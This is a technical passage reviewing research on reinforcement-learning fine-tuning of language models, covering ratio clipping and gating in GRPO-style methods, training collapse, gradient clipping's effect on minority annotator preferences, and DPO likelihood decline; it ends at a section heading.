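The product formula suggests testing what happens when ρ is replaced with 1 and the gate is kept. This removes every extreme weight but still limits movement. If extreme weights were the main problem, the gate should be unnecessary once ρ is 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained for 300 steps using GRPO, with groups of 8 outputs and two updates per batch. Removing the ratio weight slightly slowed improvement but hardly affected stability, whereas removing the gate made training clearly unstable.

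The second result fits both explanations, since an open gate also lets extreme ratios through. The run that removed both the weight and the gate is more informative. Its gradients were not multiplied by large ratios, yet training was still unstable on both Countdown and mathematics problems. GPG, a similar objective from earlier work, collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both attempts, although a strong enough KL penalty stabilized it.

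Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, reached the same conclusion with a different model and task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using outputs from older versions of the model. With the gate in place, removing the ratio weight barely changed the results. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither the gate nor the weight, collapsed. Widening the range well beyond the usual, to limits of 0.4 and 3.0, sped up training without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

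GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response, does not seem to need the weight any more than GRPO does. Yao and colleagues suggested this from preliminary results, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing the weight from GSPO did not destabilize it on Countdown.

Training on old outputs can go wrong even without noise. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old model produced them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. Without ratio weights, the push toward each answer is its frequency times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second answer and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best one. If training keeps using these outputs, it converges to the second-best answer, however many samples it has. Exact ratio weights would correct this, but if the program soon samples new outputs,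 limiting how far the model moves on each batch may be enough.

### When training is stable without clipping, and when it collapses anyway

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the Countdown setup of Zhang and colleagues, it reached a final reward of 0.74 after 300 steps, compared with 0.71 without the ratio weight and 0.73 without the gate. They think the gate mattered less because Dr. GRPO takes smaller steps, whereas GRPO enlarges the advantages in groups with similar rewards.

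The overall size of the advantages can't be the whole reason, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves this cancellation for rewards in training without a KL penalty. The difference more likely comes from how the two methods divide weight among prompts. Yao and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation, but their unclipped runs still collapsed, perhaps because their data was older.

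Another experiment shows that online training can collapse without any extreme ratio. When Zhang and colleagues made a single update per batch, every ratio was exactly 1, so clipping had no effect. GRPO improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps as the model drifted far from the reference model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not help, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. With 16 updates per batch, where clipping could act on all but the first update, GRPO stayed stable for 800 steps, though its final reward was only 0.66.

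However, training with a single update per batch isn't always unstable. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, web shopping, household tasks in a text-based simulation, and question answering with search. Performance improved steadily with one update per batch. It is unclear why these results differ from the Countdown collapse. Zhang and colleagues also saw such a collapse late in training with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

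Zhang and colleagues then replaced the gate with one that ignores ratios. It drops a response if its average log-probability per token is above −0.15, a typical token probability of about 0.86. Training stayed stable with one update per batch, and the final reward was 0.76 with 16 updates per batch. When they dropped the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps.

This does not fit the heavy-tail explanation well, because confident responses consist mostly of tokens with small gradients and ratios close to 1. About 45% of the tokens that this gate dropped had negative advantages, and training collapsed when the researchers kept the confident responses with negative advantages. YSS and colleagues likewise saw models collapse when trained only on likely tokens in badly scored answers.

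Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount d requires a KL divergence of at least about d²/(2p(1 − p)). This minimum is 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. But training changes probabilities through scores, and a probability near 1 barely changes when its score does. For a fixed change s in the token's score, the divergence is about p(1 − p)s²/2, which is largest at p = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues respond that Adam takes large steps even where gradients are small. This is plausible, but the experiments support the gate better than they support this explanation of it.

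### How large the gradient becomes without clipping

Extreme probability ratios occur in language-model training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares gradients computed from old outputs under different rules, giving their lengths as percentages of the ordinary clipped gradient's length.

| Rule | Gradient length | Angle to the clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratio clipping | 100% | 0° |
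| No clipping | 20,179% | 50.7° |
| Capped ratio weights, no gate (CISPO) | 3,273% | 49.7° |
| One combined update from fresh outputs | 98% | 47.4° |

Removing clipping made the gradient norm about 200 times as large. Capping the weights but keeping the tokens that the gate would have removed still made it 33 times as large. Much of the increase therefore probably came from including those tokens at all, and not only from the size of their ratios.

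The angles are harder to interpret because they compare the 128 strongest input directions of each layer's gradient, and a gradient and its exact opposite would have an angle of 0°. An angle of 47° shows that clipping changes which features drive the update, but not how far the update turns away from the ideal direction. The angles also compare gradients, not finished training runs. Adam and norm clipping would reduce the effect of a gradient 200 times too long, but neither would restore its direction.

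### What the alternatives do with an extreme ratio

GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 50 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the mean is 50^(1/1000), or about 1.004. The extreme token hardly changes the response's weight, but GSPO uses very narrow clipping ranges, such as 0.998 to 1.002, so if the advantage is positive, it drops all 1,000 tokens from the gradient. In a 4,000-token response, the same token would give a mean of about 1.001, and the whole response would stay.

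CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, used a cap of 5, so a ratio of 50 gives a weight of 5, whatever the sign of the advantage. Every token keeps its gradient, so training continues to raise the probability of a token that has already become five times as likely if its advantage is positive. CISPO is a useful test of the two explanations because it removes extreme weights without stopping further changes in token probabilities.

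Lei and colleagues found that CISPO collapsed on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whether it trained on fresh or old outputs. Rewards suddenly dropped, and the model's token choices became almost random. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, CISPO scored 74.3% on Countdown with 2 updates per batch and 55.1% with 16. DAPO, which keeps the gate, scored 73.3% and 74.4%. On mathematics and questions about tables, however, CISPO's scores fell at most slightly more than DAPO's.

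*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes M2PO as removing the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the average over the batch falls below a budget. Lei and colleagues used a budget of 0.04 in their tests, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20% in a token's probability. A token with a ratio of 50 has a squared log-ratio of 15.3, so it is among the first removed if the batch exceeds the budget. But in a batch of 10,000 tokens where the other ratios are close to 1, it adds only 0.0015 to the average, so M2PO keeps it.

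Lei and colleagues propose MinPRO, which modifies CISPO by multiplying each token's ratio by the smallest ratio among earlier tokens in the response. They tested all these methods on outputs used zero, two or four rounds after they were generated, with 16 updates per round. The scores below are the 8-billion-parameter model's averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | No delay | Two rounds | Four rounds |
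|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

GRPO and GSPO lost about 10 points when outputs were old, probably because many tokens were outside the clipping range from the start. CISPO lost only about 2 points, but these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse. Removing the gradient from tokens outside the range evidently protects a run, but it also discards useful training signal, and it discards more as the data gets older.

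Lei and colleagues also tried the theoretically correct weight, the product of all ratios up to the current token, under the same cap. With a delay of four rounds, it scored 52.7, below every simpler weight they tried, as one would expect given the high variance of such products.

Ordered Policy Optimization (Cho and Xu, 2026) is the method most directly based on heavy-tail theory. Cho and Xu argue that a ratio outside a fixed range is not necessarily unreliable, because the variance depends on how often extreme ratios occur. They describe the tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of values above a high threshold. Its shape parameter k is 1 divided by the tail index, so the variance is finite when k is below 1/2. In one of their examples, most ratios fall outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, but k is 0.49, so the variance is still finite.

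The method sorts the ratios in each batch, selects the most extreme ones in the direction set by their advantages, and gives them targets spaced like draws from a Pareto tail with k = 0.33. With 64 positive-advantage samples, for example, it selects 12 ratios, and a threshold of 1.2 gives them targets from about 1.20 to 1.76. A quadratic penalty then pulls each ratio toward its target, so a ratio that overshoots moves back, which ordinary clipping does not ensure.

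The penalty can produce very large gradients. If a token with an advantage of 1 had a ratio of 50 and a target of 1.76, its weight would be about −3,200, whereas clipping would set it to zero. The method therefore depends on ratios never getting that large. Cho and Xu tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where it was among the strongest methods. They did not test it on language models, where ratios have no true power-law tail and the variance argument is weaker.

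### Momentum and numerical mismatch

Momentum is one reason ratio clipping can also fail to do what its formula suggests. Fontana and colleagues prove that Adam keeps moving the parameters past the edge of the clipping range after the gradient has become zero, because its running average still contains earlier gradients. With the usual settings, this average keeps 90% of its value at each step, so the next three steps are about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the normal size. Together they equal about 2.4 normal steps. If the gradient stayed at zero indefinitely, the total would approach 9.

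The overshoot is largest if every token reaches the edge at once. In practice, the tokens still in range supply new gradients, and sampling new outputs soon resets all the ratios to 1. Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, since GRPO can converge with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect. However, the Countdown run collapsed with a single update per batch, which is a reason for caution.

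The other problem is a numerical mismatch. Many systems generate outputs with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.0015 and the training program gives it 0.0010. The ratio is 0.67, so if the advantage is negative, clipping drops the token before any update has changed its probability. The same gap of 0.0005 at a probability of 0.5 would give a ratio of 0.999.

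Zhao and colleagues estimate that the average squared log-ratio due to this mismatch grows like (1 − q)/q, where q is the token's probability in the training program. At q = 0.001 it is about 1,000 times as large as at q = 0.5. The largest false ratios therefore occur when the sampler picks a very unlikely token at a position where the model gives another token nearly all the probability. Some of these ratios cause false clipping, while others are not clipped and give tokens with negative advantages too much weight.

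Recomputing the old probabilities with the training program avoids false clipping at the first update, though the outputs still come from a slightly different distribution. It also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, GRPO with this step took 3.37 hours per pass over the data, and their method without it took 2.85 hours.

Zhao and colleagues propose dropping a token if its squared log-ratio is too large relative to the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is at that position. This allows larger changes where the model is less certain. They tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that generated outputs and trained at the same time. Plain GRPO scored 28.9%, M2PO 33.7% and the new method 37.3%, close to the 38.6% that GRPO reached when training waited for fresh outputs. The comparison does not show how much of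 the gain came from removing numerical noise, because the method also handles outdated outputs.

### Discarding a gradient when the output layer surges

When Miao and colleagues reused a whole batch for several updates, performance rose faster at first and then fell sharply. At the same moment, the weights of the output layer, which turns the hidden state into token scores, began to change abruptly, while the attention and feed-forward layers remained stable.

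They attribute the surge to rare tokens with negative advantages and very large ratios, which clipping does not limit. This is the best evidence that extreme ratios can contribute to collapse. The other factors in the output layer's gradient vary much less, so a surge in that gradient suggests either large ratios or many tokens whose gradients point in the same direction.

They also prove a connection between the gradient and the change in the model. Let G be the length of the output layer's gradient, and let D be the average of ρ² − 1 over the batch, a measure of how far the model has moved from the one that produced the outputs. Then

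D ≥ G²/c − 1,

where c depends on the largest advantage, hidden state and score gradient in the batch. A very long gradient therefore proves that the model has moved. The converse does not hold, and if G² is below c, the formula guarantees nothing.

Their method, Dynamic Gradient Gating, monitors G and checks whether each new value is unusually high compared with recent ones. If so, it discards the whole gradient before it reaches Adam and stops reusing the batch. Norm clipping would shorten the gradient but still let its direction enter Adam's running averages. In their experiments, gating matched or exceeded the results of using each batch once, while needing up to 2.93 times fewer outputs and running up to 2.14 times as fast. Because gating both discards the gradient and ends the reuse, these results don't show which of the two matters more.

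### Would a learned preference reward change the picture?

Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics, puzzles, search and tool use. The ablations of the ratio weight and the gate did not use a reward model trained on human preferences, and most used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

When answers are checkable, many groups of outputs are all correct or all incorrect and so contribute no gradient. In the Countdown run with the confidence-based gate, about 49% of the dropped tokens came from such groups. A learned reward gives almost every output a slightly different score, so most of those tokens would have nonzero advantages and the same gate would discard more training signal. More tokens would also contribute gradients that could move the model.

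Most of these experiments left out the KL penalty that preference fine-tuning usually includes. The penalty also limits how far the policy moves, so ratio clipping may matter less when the penalty is used. This could depend on the penalty's coefficient, since a KL penalty stabilized the GPG-style runs of Zhang and colleagues only when it was strong enough.

Ratio clipping cannot replace this penalty, because it compares the model with the version that produced the current batch, and that version changes with every batch. A token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch becomes more than ten times as likely after 13 batches without leaving the clipping range. If the reward model is accurate only near its training data, this gradual drift may be more dangerous than a single large step.

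PPO with a critic may be more exposed than GRPO to large negative advantages, which ratio clipping does not limit even when the ratio is also large. Garg and colleagues observed such advantages in simulated robots.

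## Which preferences lose weight?

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B and the other 20% prefer B. A model with a single parameter z predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability q = σ(z), and training fits z with the logistic loss. A vote for A then has a gradient of length 1 − q, which pushes q up, and a vote for B has a gradient of length q, which pushes it down. Without clipping, training settles where the two pushes cancel:

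0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.2 × q, which gives q = 0.8.

The model has learned the true split. At this point each majority vote has a gradient of length 0.2 and each minority vote one of length 0.8, because the minority votes are the ones that the model predicts badly. A per-example clipping threshold c below 0.8 therefore shortens only the minority's gradients, and the balance becomes

0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.2 × c, which gives q = 1 − c/4.

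With a threshold of 0.5, the model settles at an 87.5% probability of predicting A, and with 0.1, at 97.5%. As the threshold approaches zero, this probability, q, approaches 100%. For a minority share s and threshold c, q = 1 − c × s/(1 − s), so even with a minority of 45%, a model trained with a threshold of 0.1 predicts A 91.8% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to DPO when many people label one pair. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that reversing a label changes the pair's gradient only along one direction, which depends on the text, not the label. The gradient's length along that direction varies from pair to pair, and a fixed threshold shrinks longer gradients more. If a threshold acts like 0.5 in the example for one pair, it acts like 0.125 for a pair whose log-probability gradients differ by four times as much,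 and the model learns an 80% majority as 96.9%. Clipping may therefore reduce the weight of minority views more on long responses than on short ones.

Norm clipping, applied after averaging the batch, has a much weaker effect here. The average gradient of 64 votes is q minus the share of votes for A. At q = 0.8, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 therefore affects only about 4% of batches, and q settles at 80.03%. Even with a threshold so small that only the sign of the average matters, q ends at 79.7%, not 100%.

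Real batches mix many prompts, and norm clipping may be active at every step. In the preference runs of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to build a Cantonese reasoning model, the gradient norm of the 30-billion-parameter model stayed near 50 for the whole epoch, while the clipping threshold was 1. Clipping therefore divided every update by roughly the same number, much as a lower learning rate would, without favoring one pair over another. A pair with an unusually large gradient does lose some weight under norm clipping, because it increases the gradient norm of every batch that contains it, but the other pairs in those batches lose the same proportion.

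### Evidence from private training

Most of the evidence that clipping harms some groups more than others comes from differentially private training, mainly of classifiers. The standard method, DP-SGD, combines per-example clipping with random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for under-represented classes and subgroups. For example, a gender classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap.

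Clipping and noise could each cause this. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, separated the two by approximating how one training step changes a group's loss. For small steps, the part due to clipping is about

η × ⟨g_group, g − g_clipped⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g_group is the group's own average gradient, and g and g_clipped are the average gradients over all the data before and after clipping. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A group therefore loses most when its own gradient is long and resembles what clipping removed. How rare the group is matters only indirectly.

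Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, then asked whether the damage comes from shorter steps or from steps in the wrong direction. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with 8s making up only about 1% of the images. In two runs without noise, one combined the unclipped gradient's direction with the clipped gradient's length, and the other did the reverse. Using the clipped length left the loss on 8s at 0.005, whereas using the clipped direction raised it to 0.518. For the common digit 2, the losses were 0.002 and 0.076.

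| Training run | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped length only, no noise | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Clipped direction only, no noise | 96.8% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| Global scaling with noise | 92.0% | 65.5% |

The first two rows come from a separate experiment, evidently with different settings, since ordinary training in the third row did worse on 8s than the run with clipped lengths. Results are comparable only within each experiment.

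The last row shows global scaling, a remedy that fits the explanation. It multiplies nearly all gradients by the same factor and clips only those above a much higher limit, so the average gradient keeps its direction. With global scaling, private training lowered accuracy on 8s by 18.8 points instead of 57.9. Esipova and colleagues saw a similar improvement for photographs of people with glasses, a small and difficult group in a dataset of celebrity faces. Clipping can also do more harm to a group that isn't rare. In a census dataset with equal numbers of men and women, it harmed one sex more than the other.

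None of this is direct evidence about preferences. No one appears to have compared how well a preference-tuned model predicts majority and minority annotators with and without per-example clipping. In the nearest test, *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained two language models to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, politics and gender roles. Models trained with DP-SGD predicted the answers less accurately than models trained with methods that randomize the labels and leave the gradients unchanged. But the DP-SGD models learned from one summary answer per question, such as the median or the most common answer. When answers split 80/20, such a summary removes the minority before training begins, so a comparison of overall errors can't show how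 clipping would have affected the minority.

Per-example clipping is also hard to apply to large models. Jiang and colleagues point out that large training systems split gradients across processors and never assemble the complete gradient for a single example. Large preference runs therefore rarely use per-example clipping, the operation with the clearest bias against minorities.

### Wrong labels and sincere disagreement

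An annotator who clicks on B by mistake produces the same gradient as one who sincerely prefers B, because the gradient depends on the text, the label and the model, not on why the annotator chose B. Any rule that uses only the gradient or the loss to reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model must therefore treat both cases alike.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20–40%, though this counts ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. Random label errors shrink the majority that the model learns, which is the opposite of clipping's effect. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, a true majority of 80% becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% in the data. Clipping each gradient at 0.425 would restore exactly 80%. But at the same threshold, a true majority of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 95% becomes 87%. No single threshold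 corrects the errors on every question, and this one exaggerates the majority on the questions that divide people most.

Clipping is not a strong defense against wrong labels either. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that clipping parameter gradients does little to counter them, because outliers keep some influence. In the example above, a contradicting vote always pulls with strength c, however confident the model is. The same 2020 work proposes clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability instead. If the model gives a label probability u, that gradient has length 1/u, and the gradient for z is u × (1 − u) times as long. Capping 1/u at a limit τ therefore caps the pull at τ × u × (1 − u), which approaches zero as u does, so a label that the model rates very improbable has almost no effect. But in the 80/20 example, any τ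 of 4 or less pushes the model's prediction from 80% to 100%.

ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to preference pairs. In place of DPO's logistic factor a = σ(−β × m), it weights each pair in proportion to

a × (1 + α × (1 − a)),

with α = 14 in the main experiments. This weight peaks when the model is nearly undecided and falls to a quarter of the peak when the model strongly contradicts the label. It corresponds to adding α × σ(−β × m) to the DPO loss.

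The added term can be robust to random errors because its optimum depends only on which side has the majority. For the 80/20 question, its average is 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.8 − 0.6 × q, which is lowest at q = 1. Random errors flatten the slope but don't change its sign as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. The DPO term keeps the optimum of the combined loss below q = 1. With α = 14, the optimum is q = 97.8% for an 80% majority and 88.5% for a 60% majority. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly for this reason, writing that its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities".

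The full method also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and generates new pairs for their prompts. To test it, Liang and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels. The table gives win rates for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, judged by GPT-4. UltraFeedback is a dialogue dataset, and TL;DR is a dataset of summaries.

| Data and method | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
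|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| UltraFeedback, ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| UltraFeedback, full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| TL;DR, full ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

The gains are substantial when many labels are wrong, but with no added errors, the new loss on its own did slightly worse than DPO on UltraFeedback. The best α was also smaller for dialogue than for summarization, which Liang and colleagues attribute to summarization being more objective. This would be expected if strong suppression discards real differences of taste along with mistakes.

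The experiments cannot measure the harm to people with minority views, because random reversals contain no consistent minority view and a single judge applies one standard to every answer. The filtering results give some idea of the risk. On TL;DR, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had reversed labels, compared with 34% for the DPO loss. The ROPO loss detects reversed labels better, but 40% of the pairs it would discard still had their original labels.

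Telling a slip from a sincere preference requires information from outside the gradient. If the same person labels the pair again, a slip is unlikely to recur, but a sincere preference should, and it should often appear among people with similar views too. Datasets that keep annotator identities and repeated labels would allow this check.

### How group normalization divides weight among prompts

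Online training can also shift weight between preferences without clipping anything. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies a requirement and 0 otherwise, and let the pass rate p be the probability that it earns 1. In a large group, subtracting the group's mean reward gives successful outputs an advantage of 1 − p and the others −p, so the mean absolute advantage is 2p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which makes the mean absolute advantage 2√(p(1 − p)).

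| Pass rate | Without division | With division | With division, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Some researchers say that GRPO gives too much weight to prompts with extreme pass rates, and others say that it suppresses them, but the two claims are compatible. Relative to an evenly split prompt, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has 36% of the signal without the division and 60% with it. The division raises the extreme prompt's relative signal but still leaves it below that of the even prompt.

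Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the first claim precise. Without the division, training maximizes the average pass rate, so one point of improvement counts equally on every prompt. With it, training in large groups maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), so a small improvement counts more at a pass rate of 10%, where the slope is 3.3, than at 50%, where it is 2. Using the pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%.

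Small groups weaken the effect because more of them have uniform rewards and drop out. A group of 8 outputs has uniform rewards 43% of the time at a pass rate of 10% and 92% of the time at 1%. In a simulation with groups of 8, Bay and Yearick found that the division raised the extreme problems' share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the second claim in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They prove that among groups with mixed results, correct answers to hard prompts receive too small an advantage. At a pass rate of 5%, a correct answer beats the true average by 0.95, but in a group of 8 the answer itself raises the group's mean by an eighth, so its advantage averages only 0.83. If GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation, a higher learning rate makes up for this, because over all groups, including those with uniform results, subtracting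 the group mean shrinks advantages by the same factor of 7/8 at every pass rate. With the division, advantages on hard prompts shrink further. The only correct answer among 8 gets an advantage of 2.65, the cap for that group size, where the true mean and standard deviation would give 4.36.

When the reward is learned from preferences, group normalization can also hide how much annotators agree. Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model has learned one question on which 95% of annotators agree and another on which only 55% do. The two answers' scores differ by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 on the first question and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 on the second. If half of the outputs give each answer, group normalization turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. Training then pushes against the answer preferred by 45% of annotators as hard as against the answer preferred by 5%. Without dividing by the group's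 standard deviation, the push against the 5% answer would be about 15 times as strong as the push against the 45% answer.

### Separate baselines for groups of users

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO's normalization favors dominant preferences and suppresses minority ones. Its method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters with similar tastes. It then normalizes each reward using the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far for the user's cluster, instead of only the rewards for the current outputs.

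They tested it at Apple on a movie recommendation task, in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picks the film a user watched next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points, so most of the gain was common to all clusters. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, which suggests real differences between clusters matter. Another personalization method, Variational Preference Learning, raised accuracy to 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points.

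The proposed mechanism is less convincing than the results. Each GRPO group contains answers to one prompt for one user, so the normalization never mixes different users' rewards. If a user is hard to please, the group mean is low, but the better answers still receive positive advantages. P-GRPO's advantage equals GRPO's times the ratio of the group's standard deviation to the cluster's, plus an offset that is the same for every output in the group. This ratio gives more weight to prompts whose outputs vary in reward more than usual for the cluster. The improvement may come from this reweighting rather than from recovering minority signals that GRPO had suppressed. The rewards were also proxies for preferences, such as the correct next film or word overlap with a user's actual review.

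### When training should reproduce a split

Some researchers design rewards that depend on how many outputs in a group give the same answer, so that a model reproduces the range of opinion in a population instead of giving only the best-scoring answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO can defeat this purpose.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward for each answer is twice its share in the real population, minus the fraction of the other outputs in the group that give the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model's answers match the real distribution.

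With two outputs per question, GRPO cancels the penalty for repetition. In the 80/20 question, if both outputs are A, they receive the same reward and neither has an advantage. If one is A and the other B, they receive 1.6 and 0.4, so the update always favors A over B, and training ends with A alone. Larger groups restore only part of the penalty. For a 60/40 split, Gao and colleagues' formula gives 80/20 with groups of 4 and 73/27 with groups of 8.

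The experiment agreed with the theory. After 200 steps, the squared distance between the model's answers and the real distribution on questions it had not seen had changed as follows.

| Method | 2 outputs | 4 outputs | 8 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

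With two outputs, at least 90% of the GRPO model's samples agreed with each other on 97% of the test items. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, with an error of 0.51 for two outputs and 0.21 for four. Subtracting the group mean causes the problem. An output that repeats another lowers both outputs' rewards, and the subtraction credits it for lowering the other's reward. To correct this, Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward.

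The same problem appeared with a reward model trained on preferences. On open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues multiplied the model's score by a bonus for differing from the other output. The number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.3 to 2.7 under GRPO and rose slightly to 4.6 under Team-GRPO. GRPO's individual answers scored higher, so a developer who checked only the average score would have missed the drop in distinct answers.

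### Large gradients do not always belong to minorities

The examples above assume that minorities have larger gradients, but other differences can matter more. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on several kinds of checkable problem at once, sampling each kind equally often (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for programming tasks was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, simple arithmetic had a squared norm up to 33 times that of the others, so its gradients were up to 5.7 times as long.

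Larger gradients did not mean that the model had more to learn. Programming was among the least improved of the four tasks, and arithmetic improved least of the three mathematics datasets in the second half of training. Sampling tasks with larger gradients more often lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5% on the four tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the three mathematics datasets. Rewards, advantages and response lengths did not explain the gradient imbalance.

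When some tasks in a training mixture dominate the gradient, per-example clipping could help the neglected tasks, because it would mostly shorten gradients from the dominant ones. Clipping the gradient of the whole batch would leave the imbalance within each batch unchanged. Preference datasets also mix tasks, from casual conversation to code and safety, and a minority view on one task may produce smaller gradients than a consensus view on another. Recording gradient lengths by task and annotator group before choosing a threshold would show which preferences lose weight under clipping.

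## Can gradient clipping keep DPO from collapsing?

DPO can widen the margin by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to outputs that nobody preferred. Norm clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, so it can slow this process but cannot reverse it. Clipping helps more when a modified version of DPO gives a few pairs very large weights.

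### Both responses become less likely

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the failure in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, after five epochs on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 on average, and that of preferred responses by 11.90. The margin therefore grew by 14.45, which lowers the DPO loss, even though a typical preferred response had become about 150,000 times less likely. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a drop of about 11% in each token's probability. The log-probability of unrelated text fell even more, by 27.55, while that of the model's own most likely continuation rose by 5.85.

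The pattern varies between models. On the same data, preferred responses lost only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that training on summaries made both preferred and rejected responses less likely in Llama-3 8B but more likely in Mistral 7B. A rise in both is also risky, because a rejected response may be unsafe.

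A fall in the likelihoods of both responses isn't always harmful either. If developers sampled both from the model, the preferred one may just be the better of two poor answers, and there is no reason to make it more likely. The fall matters more when the preferred response is a good demonstration, such as a correct solution. Even then, it is only a warning sign, and output quality may not have collapsed.

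Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tracked DPO's collapse in a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. Preferred responses gained probability at first, but later began to lose it along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

### How the two gradients interact

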